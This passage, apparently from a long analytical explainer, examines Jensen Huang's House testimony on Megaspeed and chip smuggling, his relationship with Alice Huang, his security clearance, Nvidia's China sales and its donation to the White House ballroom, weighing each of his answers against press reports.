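In their summary, the chairmen say Huang claimed to lack "basic knowledge" of Megaspeed. Their page references place the main questions about its business between pages 16 and 19 of the transcript.

Huang knew roughly how much Megaspeed had bought from Nvidia. He put the sales at "a few billion dollars," according to *Jensen Huang transcript shows ‘a willful blindness’, House chairs say* (Stanciuc, 2026). That fits the $4.8 billion in earlier reports. Yet on the night of the interview, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority published a list of takeaways that included Nvidia's revenue from Megaspeed among the facts he did not know or recall. Both accounts may be accurate if he gave a rough estimate but could not give an exact figure. But people who read only the takeaways would have thought he had no idea how much Megaspeed had bought.

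According to the same list, Huang did not know or recall how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries, what checks Nvidia had made on the company or on Alice Huang, or why Nvidia had stopped selling to it. He said he had previously thought Megaspeed had "good operations."

The chief executive of a company as large as Nvidia, which took in more than $130 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, would not normally know how many chips went to a customer that accounts for a percent or two of sales. Huang's answer about subsidiaries is harder to understand. Commerce had named Megaspeed's affiliates in a public filing eight days before the interview, and Malaysia's inquiry into one of them, Speedmatrix, was already in the news. Huang's lawyers may have told him to testify only to what he had known at the time and to leave out what he had read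 since. That is ordinary advice and would produce answers like this one, but it would also mean that the committees learned very little about what he knew on the day he testified.

His most substantive defense was that Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's sites and found nothing to support the smuggling claims. This deserves some weight, because Nvidia's staff know what the equipment looks like and the company would be in serious trouble if it had invented the visits. But Huang said he did not recall what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed, so he could not vouch for the work behind that conclusion. To judge it, the committees would need to know when Nvidia's staff visited, how many of the data centers they saw and whether they matched serial numbers to invoices. Nvidia should have those records, and Congress can ask for them.

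The timing of the "no sell" decision further complicates the defense. Huang testified that he learned only afterwards that Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off in 2025, and that he did not know why. On the government's timeline, Nvidia acted the month after investigators asked for its sales records. The reason may be innocent, because a cautious legal department will often drop a customer once it learns that the government is investigating, whatever its own inspectors have found. That would explain both the clean site visits and the decision to stop selling. But it is also possible that someone at Nvidia went through the records that Commerce wanted and saw a problem. Huang's testimony doesn't settle which explanation is right.

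Most chief executives would expect to be told before their company gave up a customer worth billions in the middle of a federal inquiry, and Huang knew this customer's former managing director personally. However, he testified that his general counsel, Tim Teter, was in charge of export compliance and customer checks, and a compliance department should be able to drop a suspect buyer without asking the person who most wants the sale. If Nvidia's lawyers knew of his friendship with Alice Huang, they had another reason not to tell him beforehand. Huang told the committees that he had discussed Megaspeed with Teter but did not recall the details. The House Foreign Affairs Committee places that exchange on pages 42 and 43. The obvious next step was to ask Teter the following day.

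Huang gave his written assurance about Megaspeed only "to the best of my knowledge," and over the following hours he testified that he knew little. He didn't recall the checks, didn't know why Nvidia had ended the relationship and couldn't say how many chips were involved. The assurance may well be true, but because he knew so little, it gives almost no evidence about where the chips are.

Curi reported that Huang also said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to customers it *believed* were diverting them to China or would do so. The export regulations define knowledge more broadly, to include willful blindness, and Commerce warns exporters not to "self-blind" when they see signs of trouble. A company could sincerely believe that its customer was honest and still break the rules, if the warning signs were strong enough and it chose not to look into them. Nothing public shows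 that Nvidia did this with Megaspeed, but Huang's wording doesn't rule it out. Any case against Nvidia would probably depend on what its staff saw before June 2025.

### Whether he "recanted"

The exchange about smuggling in general came just before the questions about Megaspeed. It takes up less than two of the 253 pages, from near the bottom of page 14 to the middle of page 16.

The questioners started with Huang's statement to reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." That was already too strong, because Singapore had begun charging people over purchases of AI servers earlier that year. Commerce also asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records that May, although the request may have come after his remark and may not have reached him.

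The committees repeatedly asked Huang whether he stood by that statement. According to the Republican majority, he would not answer and pointed each time to Nvidia's "strong" export compliance procedures. Eventually he said that he had seen reports of chip smuggling and did not deny it had occurred. He called smuggling a "complex problem."

By the majority's own account, Huang declined either to repeat or to disown his old claim, then said something incompatible with it. "Retreated" would be an accurate word for this. The senior House Republican's word, "recanted," is too strong, because recanting means withdrawing a statement and accepting that it was wrong. The chairmen were more accurate on December 4, when they wrote that he refused to repeat his earlier denials and admitted there was evidence of smuggling. Even that wording goes slightly too far if he said only that he had seen reports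 and did not dispute them.

There is a case for the stronger word, because Huang said the supply chain for Nvidia's own products has "too many points of leakages", which is hardly a claim that nothing has leaked. Since he was talking about Nvidia's products, it is also harder to accept Meeks's narrower reading, that Huang had not said the chips in China were Nvidia's. But someone can describe a weakness in a system without confirming that anyone has exploited it, and it seems that nobody got Huang to say explicitly that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips to China.

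The change was also less sudden than the Republicans made it sound. Huang had earlier said there was no evidence of diversion, but in June 2026, five months before he took the oath, he told stockholders that data centers built on smuggled chips would fail. He was already treating smuggling as a real activity that he had to address, and arguing that it wasn't worthwhile. The committees got him to drop his earlier position more openly.

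Huang could have said that he had been wrong, or that the evidence had changed since 2025. The second answer would have been easy to defend, because the Justice Department announced several of its largest cases after his 2025 statement. He may have refused to answer because of the SEC's inquiry into Nvidia's disclosures. If he had conceded under oath that a public statement about his company's main legal risk was false, he could have expected questions about what he knew when he made it. His refusal frustrated the committees, but it was probably the safest course for him. Two days later, he faced questions about smuggling and Megaspeed again, this time in public and from senators of both parties (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

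Huang accepted that smuggling probably happens somewhere along the chain, but he continued to say that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had followed the law and its customer Megaspeed had not smuggled chips.

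## What he said about Alice Huang, his devices and his security clearance

Investigators can look for smuggled chips, but they will have more trouble finding out whether a foreign intelligence service got close to Huang, because much of what passed between him and Alice Huang was private and only he has testified to Congress about it.

A counterintelligence officer would ask whether China's Ministry of State Security could have used the relationship to get information from Jensen Huang, influence him, or gather material to blackmail him. An intelligence service often doesn't need its target to know what is going on. It can learn a lot from him without trying to persuade him, and it can hold a secret about him for years without using it. Jensen Huang could therefore be telling the truth when he says he never suspected Alice Huang and still have been useful to Beijing.

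### His account of the relationship

*Jensen Huang Reportedly Had a Q-Level Nuclear Security Clearance* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate he met Alice Huang in late 2023 and that their sexual relationship began in 2024. The House Foreign Affairs Committee reported that he told the House they had "sporadic" communication from late 2023 until a few months before the interview. He said the relationship was both business and intimate, and that they had met for sex a handful of times. His House and Senate answers differ on when the relationship ended.

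Some of those meetings were in Beijing and Shanghai, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). The location matters because the Ministry of State Security can watch a visitor or bug a room far more freely in China than in California.

The two also appeared together in public. The Straits Times lists an industry party in Taipei in June 2024 and a dinner that Huang hosted in Taiwan in May 2025. By then, both Singapore and the US were investigating Megaspeed, though Huang may not have known it.

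"A few months" before December 2026 would be roughly the summer. If that is right, Huang was still in touch with Alice Huang when he joined the president's science council in March and when he traveled to China with Trump in May. By then he was regularly talking to the president about AI, so an intelligence service could have learned much more from him than in 2023.

Jensen Huang testified that it "never crossed my mind" that Alice Huang was a Chinese agent, NPR reported. He said the US government had never briefed him about her. This fits the Times report that US agencies told Trump about the relationship but did not warn Jensen Huang. The lack of a warning makes his denial more believable.

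His denial that he gave her confidential information is only partly reassuring, even if it is true. Companies use "confidential" for things like product plans and customer contracts, but an intelligence service would also like to know where Huang is going next week, which officials he trusts and whether he expects the next export license to be approved. Someone close to him could learn these things in ordinary conversation.

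### Influence and blackmail

Huang denied that Alice Huang had lobbied him on chip policy. According to NPR, he said she had not asked him to oppose tighter export controls, to press Trump to allow H200 or Blackwell sales to China, or to tell her what he and the president discussed. He said he had never asked her or her husband to connect him with Chinese officials or help with regulators there.

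These denials are plausible, partly because Huang already had his own commercial reasons to want the controls loosened, so she would have had little to ask for.

The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia CEO says suspected Chinese spy was able to reach his devices* reported Jensen Huang's testimony that Alice Huang contacted him after the Singapore authorities questioned her. He said he then spoke to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and understood that Teter had asked the Commerce Department what had happened. That inquiry was probably Teter's August 2025 approach to the Commerce investigators.

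This may have been innocent, since an executive who hears that a customer is in legal trouble should tell the company's lawyer. As The Jerusalem Post noted, the transcript does not show that Commerce intervened in Singapore's inquiry. But if this was the August approach, it came two months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Few people connected with a customer that Nvidia had cut off could have reached Nvidia's chief executive directly and prompted its top lawyer to call the US government. An intelligence service would value such access even if she never mentioned export policy.

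Moolenaar also asked whether Huang had ever thought that Alice Huang and Chinese intelligence could have leverage over him, according to the Select Committee on the CCP. An affair gives others leverage mainly while it is secret, and this one could have done so from 2024 until The New York Times reported it on October 29, 2026. No public evidence shows that anyone threatened to expose him. Huang testified that he never felt the relationship could be a national security risk, which suggests he did not think about blackmail at the time.

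### The devices

The exchange about his devices runs from page 34, line 17 to page 35, line 20 of the transcript. A questioner asked whether Alice Huang had ever had unmonitored access to them, and Huang said, "I do not believe so." The questioner then asked whether he had ever fallen asleep in, or stepped out of, a room that held his devices and that she could enter. Huang said yes, and that he believed this was in Shanghai in 2024. He said his devices included a smartphone and a personal computer, and that he kept nonpublic information about Nvidia's business on them.

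These two answers are compatible, because Huang could have taken the first question to be about whether Alice Huang had used his devices, while the second was only about whether she'd had the chance. On the night of the interview, the House Foreign Affairs Committee wrote that she "had unmonitored access" at least once. Three days later, it wrote in its index to the transcript that she "could have had access," which is closer to what Huang conceded.

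The testimony shows that Alice Huang had an opportunity to get into his devices but, as The Jerusalem Post pointed out, not that she touched them, unlocked them or saw anything on them. A yes or no doesn't give enough detail to judge how useful that opportunity was. Modern phones and most business laptops encrypt what they store, so someone left alone with a locked one usually can't read it without the passcode. But someone who has spent a lot of time with the owner may have watched him type it in. With the passcode, she could have read his messages or photographed documents in a few minutes. A trained person with the right tools might also have installed software that kept sending information out afterwards, although that is difficult on an up-to-date phone.

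On the other hand, the Ministry of State Security could have got into a hotel room in Shanghai without Alice Huang's help. Security advisers commonly tell executives to assume that China's government can reach any device they leave in a hotel there, and to travel with a spare phone and laptop that hold no company data. If Huang took his everyday devices to Shanghai, he ran a serious risk even before she entered the room.

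The value of the information is also unclear. Chip designs are enormous files that companies keep on engineering systems, so they were probably not on his phone. His email and calendar are a more likely source, which could have contained product schedules, large orders or notes on talks with officials. Those would still be useful to a government deciding how fast to build up its own chip industry.

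The Associated Press reported that Huang has handed the devices over to Nvidia and that senators want a forensic examination of them. If examiners found spyware, it would be strong evidence of a breach, though not necessarily of who was responsible. We would learn much less if they found none, because routine logs from 2024 have probably been overwritten, good spyware can erase its traces, and Huang may have replaced his phone since then. Nvidia has an interest in the result, so an examination by an outside laboratory would be more convincing.

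### What a clearance holder must report

A US security clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a certain level. The usual levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, depending on how much damage a leak could do. TS/SCI, which came up in the interview, stands for Top Secret with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information. SCI is mostly material about intelligence sources and methods. Officials divide it into compartments and grant access to each one separately. Even someone with the right clearance may see a document only if he needs it for his work.

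Since 2017, a government-wide rule, Security Executive Agent Directive 3, has required people who hold security clearances to report any contact outside their official duties with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service. They must also report a continuing association with a foreign national that involves affection, personal obligation or intimacy, even if they have no reason to suspect the person. The reports are meant to let security officials check the person and warn the clearance holder early.

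Clearance applicants must also disclose "close and/or continuing contact" with foreigners, and officials look harder at contacts from countries such as China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Huang held clearance allowing him access to US nuclear secrets until 2026*, which cites CNN.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee wrote that the terms of a clearance required Huang to disclose his "extramarital affairs." This is slightly wrong, because the directive does not list affairs as such. Huang's duty to report this one came from Alice Huang's being a foreign national. Keeping it secret from his family made it more dangerous, because it gave someone a possible means of blackmail.

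This contact was intimate and lasted more than two years, and it seems to be exactly what the rule is for. A lawyer could still argue that sporadic messages and a handful of meetings do not amount to a "continuing association."

### His answers about the clearance

Stanciuc quotes the main exchanges. Asked which clearance he held, Huang said, "I'm not certain, sir." He was not familiar with the term TS/SCI, did not know which agency had granted his clearance and did not recall a briefing on its obligations. Asked whether he had held an active clearance during the affair, he said, "I believe so." He did not recall telling the government about his contact with Alice Huang.

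Two days later, CNN reported that Huang had a Q clearance, as McKay (2026) summarizes in *That Security Clearance Jensen Huang Wasn't Sure He Had*. The Energy Department uses this clearance for nuclear secrets, and it is roughly equivalent to Top Secret. He received it in 2019 through Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists use Nvidia's chips to simulate nuclear weapons tests. McKay stresses that the clearance did not let him look up whatever he liked, and the public does not know what classified information he saw, if any.

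CNN's report makes some of his answers look better and others worse. He had a Q clearance, so he may never have had a reason to learn what TS/SCI meant. It is odder that he couldn't name the agency, because he told senators the clearance was for visiting certain labs, and Los Alamos is one of the country's best-known nuclear weapons labs.

His uncertainty about whether his clearance was still active is understandable. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said on December 4 that Huang had lost it when he left Nvidia in November, according to Inquisitr's *Wright says Jensen Huang 'quite unlikely' to get clearance back* (2026). Three sources in CBS News' *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance* (2026) agreed, and said nobody had restored it as of that day. On this account, the clearance had lapsed 19 days before the interview, and he had held it throughout the affair. CNN's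 sources were vaguer about when it ended, but Wright runs the department that granted it and spoke on the record.

Wright thought Huang was "quite unlikely" to get a new clearance, although he added that not all the facts were known. His judgment is less favorable than the official assurances that Nvidia's board cited when it reinstated Huang. Both can be honest, because the government is supposed to resolve doubts about a clearance against the applicant, and no such rule applies to running a company. But the department most directly responsible for Huang's access to secrets does not seem eager to renew it.

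At the Senate hearing, Huang said he hadn't reported the relationship because his lawyers had advised him that he didn't need to. This does not contradict his House testimony, since a person can forget whether he reported something and also believe that he had no duty to. The timing of the advice matters a lot. If he got it during the relationship, he knew then that there was a question about reporting, which makes it harder to believe that he recalled so little about his obligations. If his lawyers first gave it this autumn, it can't explain why he said nothing in 2024.

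CNN's sources said officials reviewed his clearance in March 2026, when Huang joined the president's science council. If he filled in a new security form for that review, the form may be better evidence than his memory. It would have included questions about close foreign contacts, and knowingly leaving out Alice Huang could have been a crime under section 1001. Congress can ask the Energy Department whether such a form exists.

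Trump had reportedly known about the relationship since the fall of 2025, yet according to Wright, Huang kept his clearance until he resigned a year later. Either nobody told the officials who reviewed his clearance, or they knew and let him keep it.

### What he knew about Chinese espionage

Moolenaar asked Huang whether he was really unaware that the Ministry of State Security had an interest in Nvidia's technology. "Not that I recall, sir," Huang replied, according to the Associated Press. The Select Committee on the CCP says he had "no knowledge" of the ministry or of China's national security laws. The House Foreign Affairs Committee stayed closer to his words, writing in its index only that he did not recall whether he knew of Chinese intelligence's interest in Nvidia's chips.

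Even the milder version is hard to believe if it means he had no idea Chinese spies might want Nvidia's secrets. The US had restricted his best products since 2022 because of their military uses. Huang also said he was unaware of the FBI's public warnings about Chinese spying. In October 2023, around the time he met Alice Huang, the FBI's director gathered the intelligence chiefs of four allied countries at Stanford University, a short drive from Nvidia's headquarters, to warn technology companies about Chinese theft. Huang may have missed that event, but it is less likely that nobody at Nvidia ever passed on such a warning. He may have meant only that he could not remember a specific one.

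He also had a reason to answer cautiously. If he had said he knew Chinese intelligence wanted Nvidia's technology, the next question would have been why he hadn't checked who Alice Huang was. Mast asked anyway what due diligence he had done on her. Huang said he had met her. Mast replied that he had done more than that, and Huang's lawyer, Joshua Levy, interrupted. When Mast pressed him, Huang said he did not recall.

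The Chinese laws are relevant even if Alice Huang was not a spy when they met. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organizations to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. Lawyers disagree about how far this reaches in practice, and the committee goes further than the text when it describes the law as forcing every Chinese national to obey the Communist Party. But a Chinese businesswoman with family or property in China would find it hard to refuse a request from the ministry. Someone with a clearance should know this about any close Chinese contact, and a briefing would normally cover it.

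### Kang Wei

Ro Khanna asked Huang whether he knew that the investor Kang Wei was Alice Huang's husband. Huang said he believed she was married but that he did not know that person, according to the Associated Press. The exchange is on pages 148 and 149 of the transcript.

Press reports in November gave a different account. Hindustan Times' *Alice Huang's husband, Kang Wei, appeared to accept her affair* (2026) said that Kang had known Huang for a decade and had introduced the two. The Straits Times gave the same account, and Morales (2026), in *How Shanghai fund manager Kang Wei introduced his wife Alice Huang*, also said that Kang introduced them. All three articles appeared within two days, and The Straits Times attributed the information to unnamed "reports." They may all come from one original story, so they are weaker evidence than three separate investigations would be.

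The committees care partly because of Kang's business. He built data centers with Chinese state backing while his wife was involved with Huang, according to Hindustan Times' *Alice Huang’s Husband Built a Data-Center Empire Backed by the Chinese State* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Husband Built $9 Billion AI Network With China's Help* (2026) put the proposed investments linked to his companies at more than $9 billion between 2021 and 2024, though proposed investments don't always go ahead. The Greek report *Τη σύστησε στον CEO της Nvidia, γνώριζε για τη σχέση τους* (Σγούρδου, 2026) said that he had been in contact with Chinese spies.

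If these accounts are right, a man who depended on the Chinese state introduced Huang to his wife and later knew about the affair. He would then have been in a position to expose Huang, or to tell someone else who could. Counterintelligence officers pay close attention to who arranged an introduction, because intelligence services often use an acquaintance the target already trusts.

Huang's denial could still be honest. He meets thousands of people, and he may have seen Kang at conferences without learning his name, or known him by an English name. Kang might also have considered their decade-long acquaintance much closer than Huang did. But the denial is hard to reconcile with the claim that Kang personally introduced his wife to Huang, unless Kang did so without saying that they were married.

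This conflict should be easier to resolve than most. Huang told the committees that he did not know Kang, and other people's records can contradict that more directly than a claim to have forgotten him. Nvidia's email and visitor logs and Huang's calendar should show whether the two men had regular dealings. The committees could also ask any sources named by the reporters how they know.

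## What he said about sales to China and the White House

Huang told the committees that Nvidia had followed the rules on selling chips to China and argued that American companies should be able to compete there. That argument prompted questions about the White House, because Trump had personally decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China a better chip, weeks after the company gave $25 million toward his new ballroom.

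### The argument over selling to China

In his written statement, Huang argued that shutting American suppliers out of China could help Huawei gain scale and spread Chinese technological influence, Curi reported. A company that sells more chips has more money to design the next one, and more programmers learn to write software for its products. Nvidia has benefited from this itself, as developers have spent almost two decades building on its CUDA software and find it expensive to switch. If export controls force Chinese developers to switch anyway, Huawei gains their skills and can later offer other countries a full alternative to Nvidia.

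Huang accepted that there should be limits, saying in his statement that national security must determine which sales the government permits. In the interview he also agreed that the US needs to combat smuggling and have strong licensing rules for advanced chips, according to the Select Committee on the CCP. He therefore disagrees with the chairmen about which chips the rules should keep out of China, a narrower dispute than the public argument often suggests.

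Huang's argument about Huawei depends on what is holding Huawei back. If it lacks customers, Nvidia's sales in China hurt it. But many analysts think it mainly lacks manufacturing capacity, because export rules keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. In that case, Huawei can sell every chip it makes whether or not Nvidia is there, and Nvidia's chips add to China's total. Beijing's hesitation over the H200 is some evidence for Huang, since it suggests Chinese officials thought American imports would slow their own industry. But it also suggests they won't let Chinese companies stay dependent on Nvidia for long, and that dependence is the main benefit Huang promises.

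His critics can accept all of this and still oppose the sales, because they think computing power matters more. An AI company with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. An army can use the same chips to analyze satellite images or simulate weapons, and the seller can't tell from the order whether the use will be commercial or military. The H200 also gives China much more computing power than the chips it could buy before. On the Commerce Department's measure of processing power, it scores more than six times as high as the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

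Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says the US should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so Amodei has a commercial interest in the question, as Huang does.

The critics' best evidence from 2026 concerns DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company. In January, Moolenaar wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Nvidia's records showed its staff had helped DeepSeek train models more efficiently in 2024, and that China's military had later used DeepSeek's models. Moolenaar acknowledged that there was no public sign of military use when Nvidia helped. In February, Reuters reported that a senior Trump administration official said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell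 chips despite the export ban. The official did not explain how the government knew.

If both claims are right, American chips and engineering helped a company whose work reached the Chinese military. The claims don't establish how much the military gained. Nvidia replied to Moolenaar that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military, and that the military would be unwise to depend on American ones. That argument is reasonable for a weapon that will need spare parts for twenty years, but less persuasive for training a model, because the military can run the trained model on other chips.

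### Blackwell, military use and Xinjiang

According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang said on page 238 of the transcript that selling Blackwell to China would be good for America. The committee summarizes a 15-line exchange in one line, so readers can't tell from the summary whether he attached conditions. His answer follows from his general argument, since a better American chip should be harder for Huawei to displace. But if he thinks even Blackwell should go to China, it is hard to see which current Nvidia products he thinks should be kept out on national security grounds.

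According to the committee's summary of the exchange on pages 212 and 213, Huang did not know whether Nvidia is helping China train AI models on Blackwells. "Helping" could mean several things, including sending engineers, fixing software or selling chips to a data center in Malaysia that rents them to a Chinese company. Such sales were generally legal until November 16, so a flat "no" would have been risky even if Nvidia had followed every rule.

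Still, his uncertainty weakens the claim he made to stockholders in June that smugglers can't get help from Nvidia. If he doesn't know whether Nvidia is helping anyone in China train models on Blackwells, he can't personally vouch that its support staff never deal with anyone with smuggled chips. The committees could ask Nvidia for its records of support requests, which should show who asked for help, from where and with which chips.

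Most of what the public has heard about military use comes from Mast, whose charge of willful blindness included the "military applications" of Nvidia's chips, Curi reported. Huang almost certainly knew that his chips have military uses, because he got his clearance through a nuclear weapons laboratory that uses them. He could more plausibly have been unaware of specific uses by the Chinese military. He had argued on CNN in July 2025 that China's armed forces would avoid American chips because Washington could cut them off at any time. But in January 2024 Reuters had found Chinese tender records in which military bodies bought small batches of restricted Nvidia chips, so at least some were willing to take that risk.

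The committees also asked Huang about selling to a company involved in genocide. The Select Committee reports that he would still sell it chips if the sale was legal, and says this "shows no concern for human rights." Moolenaar said Huang had claimed not to know about China's persecution of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the western region of Xinjiang.

The newsletter Kashgar Times wrote in *Jensen Huang's Tech Helped Capture Uyghurs* (2026) that Nvidia processors powered a computing center in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, that the police used to predict who might commit crimes. Kashgar Times campaigns on the issue, but The New York Times also reported in 2020 that Nvidia and Intel chips powered the center. Both companies told the paper they had been unaware of any misuse, so someone at Nvidia has known about the allegation for six years. Kashgar Times adds that Nvidia lists forced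 labor as a supply chain risk in its filings and commits to following the US law against importing goods made by Uyghur forced labor. Those filings are about Nvidia's suppliers, so they don't prove that Huang knew what its customers were doing.

The condition "if it is legal" excludes more sales than it may seem to. Since 2019 the Commerce Department has blacklisted Chinese companies for their part in the surveillance of Uyghurs, and Nvidia needs a license to sell to them. A chief executive can reasonably say that elected governments should decide which foreign buyers are unacceptable. But Huang also tries to persuade the government to allow more sales, so he can't treat what the rules allow as purely somebody else's decision.

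### The H200 decision

On December 8, 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% share of the proceeds. He said the same approach would apply to Nvidia's American competitors.

The Commerce Department wrote the detailed rules in January 2026. It said it would judge each license application for a chip like the H200 on its merits, instead of presuming that it would refuse. An independent laboratory in the US has to test the chips before they go to China, and the seller has to certify that American customers will not face a shortage. Total shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of the company's shipments of that product to US customers.

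Huang testified that Trump first wanted 50% of the revenue and later came down to 25%, according to Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026). Davis (2026), in *Huang Told Congress Trump Sought a Cut of Nvidia’s China Chip Sales*, asked whether the money was meant for the Treasury or for Trump himself. Trump announced that it would go to the United States. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so in January he imposed a 25% tariff, which goes to the Treasury, on the chips when they enter the US from Taiwan for testing.

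### The ballroom donation

Trump is using private donations to build the ballroom on the site of the White House's East Wing. In 2025 he put the cost at about $300 million. According to Novaknown, Huang testified that in October 2025 "someone from the White House contacted someone on my team" about donating, and that Trump did not ask him personally. The caller presented options based on what other donors had done, and Nvidia's board chose the top one, $25 million. Huang said it "didn't occur to me to say that it wasn't appropriate."

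Democrats' accounts of this testimony caused some confusion about who asked Huang for the donation. According to the headline of Noovo Info's *Huang a dit que Trump lui avait demandé un don* (2026), Trump asked Huang for the money, and Novaknown wrote that Gregory Meeks had said the same. But in the statement Noovo quotes, Meeks said that "the Trump administration" solicited the gift. This fits Huang's testimony and the account of Ro Khanna, who said that someone at the White House, not the president, made the request.

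NBC News, citing one unnamed source, identified the caller as Meredith O'Rourke, a Trump fundraiser who does not work for the government. Huang's description could still be fair, since the White House's pledge form for the ballroom listed her as the main contact.

Nvidia asked the organizers not to name it as a donor. Huang told reporters on October 28, 2025 that the company had donated, but he did not say how much, and the White House left Nvidia off the list of 37 donors it published two weeks later. The amount became public almost a year later, when The Washington Post obtained a confidential list, according to *Nvidia and Apple each gave $25M to Trump’s ballroom, Washington Post says* (Stanciuc, 2026). The secrecy looks bad, but it was only partial, because Huang had admitted the gift on camera before Trump decided anything about the H200.

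Meeks pressed Huang on the H200 decision, which NPR says came a month after the donation. Huang replied that there was "no relationship" between the donation and the decision. The gap was slightly longer than a month, since Trump announced the decision 41 days after Huang's remark to reporters, and the White House's request came before that remark.

The sequence shows that Nvidia had a strong reason to please Trump when the request arrived. Huang said on October 31 that Trump would decide whether Nvidia could sell Blackwell in China, a market he had valued at about $50 billion. The gift was tiny by comparison, equal to about two hours of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 fiscal year. On $10 billion of H200 sales, getting Trump to accept 25% instead of 50% would save Nvidia $2.5 billion.

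But the sequence does not prove that Trump approved the sales because of the gift. He was already moving toward allowing more chip sales before anyone at Nvidia heard about donor options. In August 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China in return for 15% of the revenue, after asking for 20%. He also met Xi Jinping at the end of October and agreed to a trade truce, and Bloomberg reported on November 21 that the administration was considering H200 sales. Apple and several other donors gave $25 million too, which makes Nvidia's gift look more ordinary, though it could equally mean that many companies thought they had to pay.

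A bribery case would need evidence that someone gave or sought the money in order to influence an official decision. The minutes of the board meeting and any notes of the White House's call would be good places to start. If the caller mentioned export licenses, or a director asked what the gift would do for sales in China, Huang's denial would be much harder to believe.

When the Democrats asked about ballroom donors, a spokesperson for Trump and O'Rourke replied, "He can't be bought." In the Senate two days after the interview, Huang said the money was "not for President Trump's ballroom, for United States ballroom." That evening Trump (2026) reposted a supporter's message praising the reply.

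### Contacts and deleted messages

Huang and Trump talk often. *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump* (Boak, 2026) quotes Huang as saying in June 2026 that the president "calls me in the middle of the night." The committees asked how often he communicated with Trump and with Lutnick. Contact with Lutnick is normal because any large exporter needs to deal with the Commerce Department, but few exporters can also discuss a license with the president.

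Huang testified that he routinely deleted his messages (p. 73). When asked whether he had deleted messages with the president, he said he couldn't recall, NPR reported.

Many people delete messages for privacy or security, and an executive whom foreign spies might target has a better reason than most. But companies normally tell their staff to stop deleting relevant messages once they learn of a government investigation. Nvidia has known since May 2025 that Commerce was investigating Megaspeed, and Huang has known since November 4, 2026 that Congress wanted to question him. The committees therefore need to know whether Nvidia's lawyers ever told him to keep his messages, and whether he did. They can also seek copies from the people he messaged. Federal law requires Lutnick to preserve messages about government business, including any on his personal phone, so he should still have his exchanges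 with Huang.

Huang said he talked to Trump between the committees' request and the interview, but that they did not discuss his testimony. Huang resigned and returned during that period.

### The call from Vance

Huang's account of his reinstatement adds a detail to what Nvidia's board had announced. He testified that he himself told the directors they could get reassurance from the government. According to NPR, he said the offer came from a phone call with Vice President JD Vance, and that the administration was willing to tell the board that bringing him back would not endanger national security and that he had not done anything unlawful.

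Khanna gave a different account on CNN, saying Vance had called the *board* and urged it to reinstate Huang. The Associated Press also wrote that Trump and Vance had both personally encouraged the directors to do so. There may well have been two calls, one to Huang with the offer and one to the board to follow through on it. But reassuring directors worried about a risk is different from urging them to reinstate Huang, and the committees could ask the directors which Vance did.

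In both accounts, the man who wanted his job back told the board where it could get a favorable opinion of him. That opinion included the claim that he had broken no law, but no vice president could be sure of that while federal investigations were still open.

Two days before the interview, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett played down the risk that lapses at Nvidia had let advanced chips reach people who should not have them, but he did not confirm whether China now had the chips, according to Political Wire's *White House Downplays the Security Risk of Jensen Huang* (2026).

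### White House guidance on his testimony

Meeks said after the interview that the White House had given Huang guidance about his testimony, and the transcript supports this. Huang's lawyers handed over their emails with the White House after lawmakers asked about the "guidance," according to The News International's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang received White House guidance ahead of congressional testimony* (2026).

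The guidance came from Sean Hayes, a deputy White House counsel. Porter (2026), in *Trump Team’s Backchannel With Sex-Mad CEO’s Lawyers Exposed*, reports that Hayes told the lawyers Trump would not assert executive privilege over his private conversations with Huang. (Executive privilege lets a president keep some communications with advisers from Congress. It belongs to the president, so Huang could not have claimed it himself.) But Hayes added that Huang should discuss those conversations only with "thoughtful consideration" of how disclosure could affect US foreign policy or national security. He listed semiconductors, global trade and geopolitics among the sensitive subjects Huang knew about.

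On the day of the interview, a White House official told CNN that the White House "did not direct Jensen to assert executive privilege." According to Edwards (2026), in *Trump leaves Nvidia CEO twisting in legal jeopardy with sudden rug pull*, the Justice Department said the administration had not told Huang to avoid describing his talks with Trump.

Those statements are consistent with the emails, since Hayes gave no order. Some caution was reasonable, because Huang had traveled to China with Trump and may have heard things about the trade talks that Beijing would like to know. But the subjects Hayes listed cover most of what the committees wanted to ask about Trump. Huang depends on the administration for export licenses and had just got his job back with its help, so he would probably have taken a polite request from its lawyers seriously. The emails don't show that he withheld anything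 because of the request.

### Succession at Nvidia

Nvidia has no succession plan, and 60 people report directly to Huang, which would be a problem even if he had done nothing wrong. Khanna asked what Huang could do now so that, if he left again, a president wouldn't say "we need Jensen Huang or the AI industry is going to collapse."

"I bring something special to the company," Huang replied, according to NPR. He called himself the longest-running chief executive in technology and cited his relationships and his understanding of the industry. He said Nvidia prefers to develop a pool of possible successors for the board to choose from.

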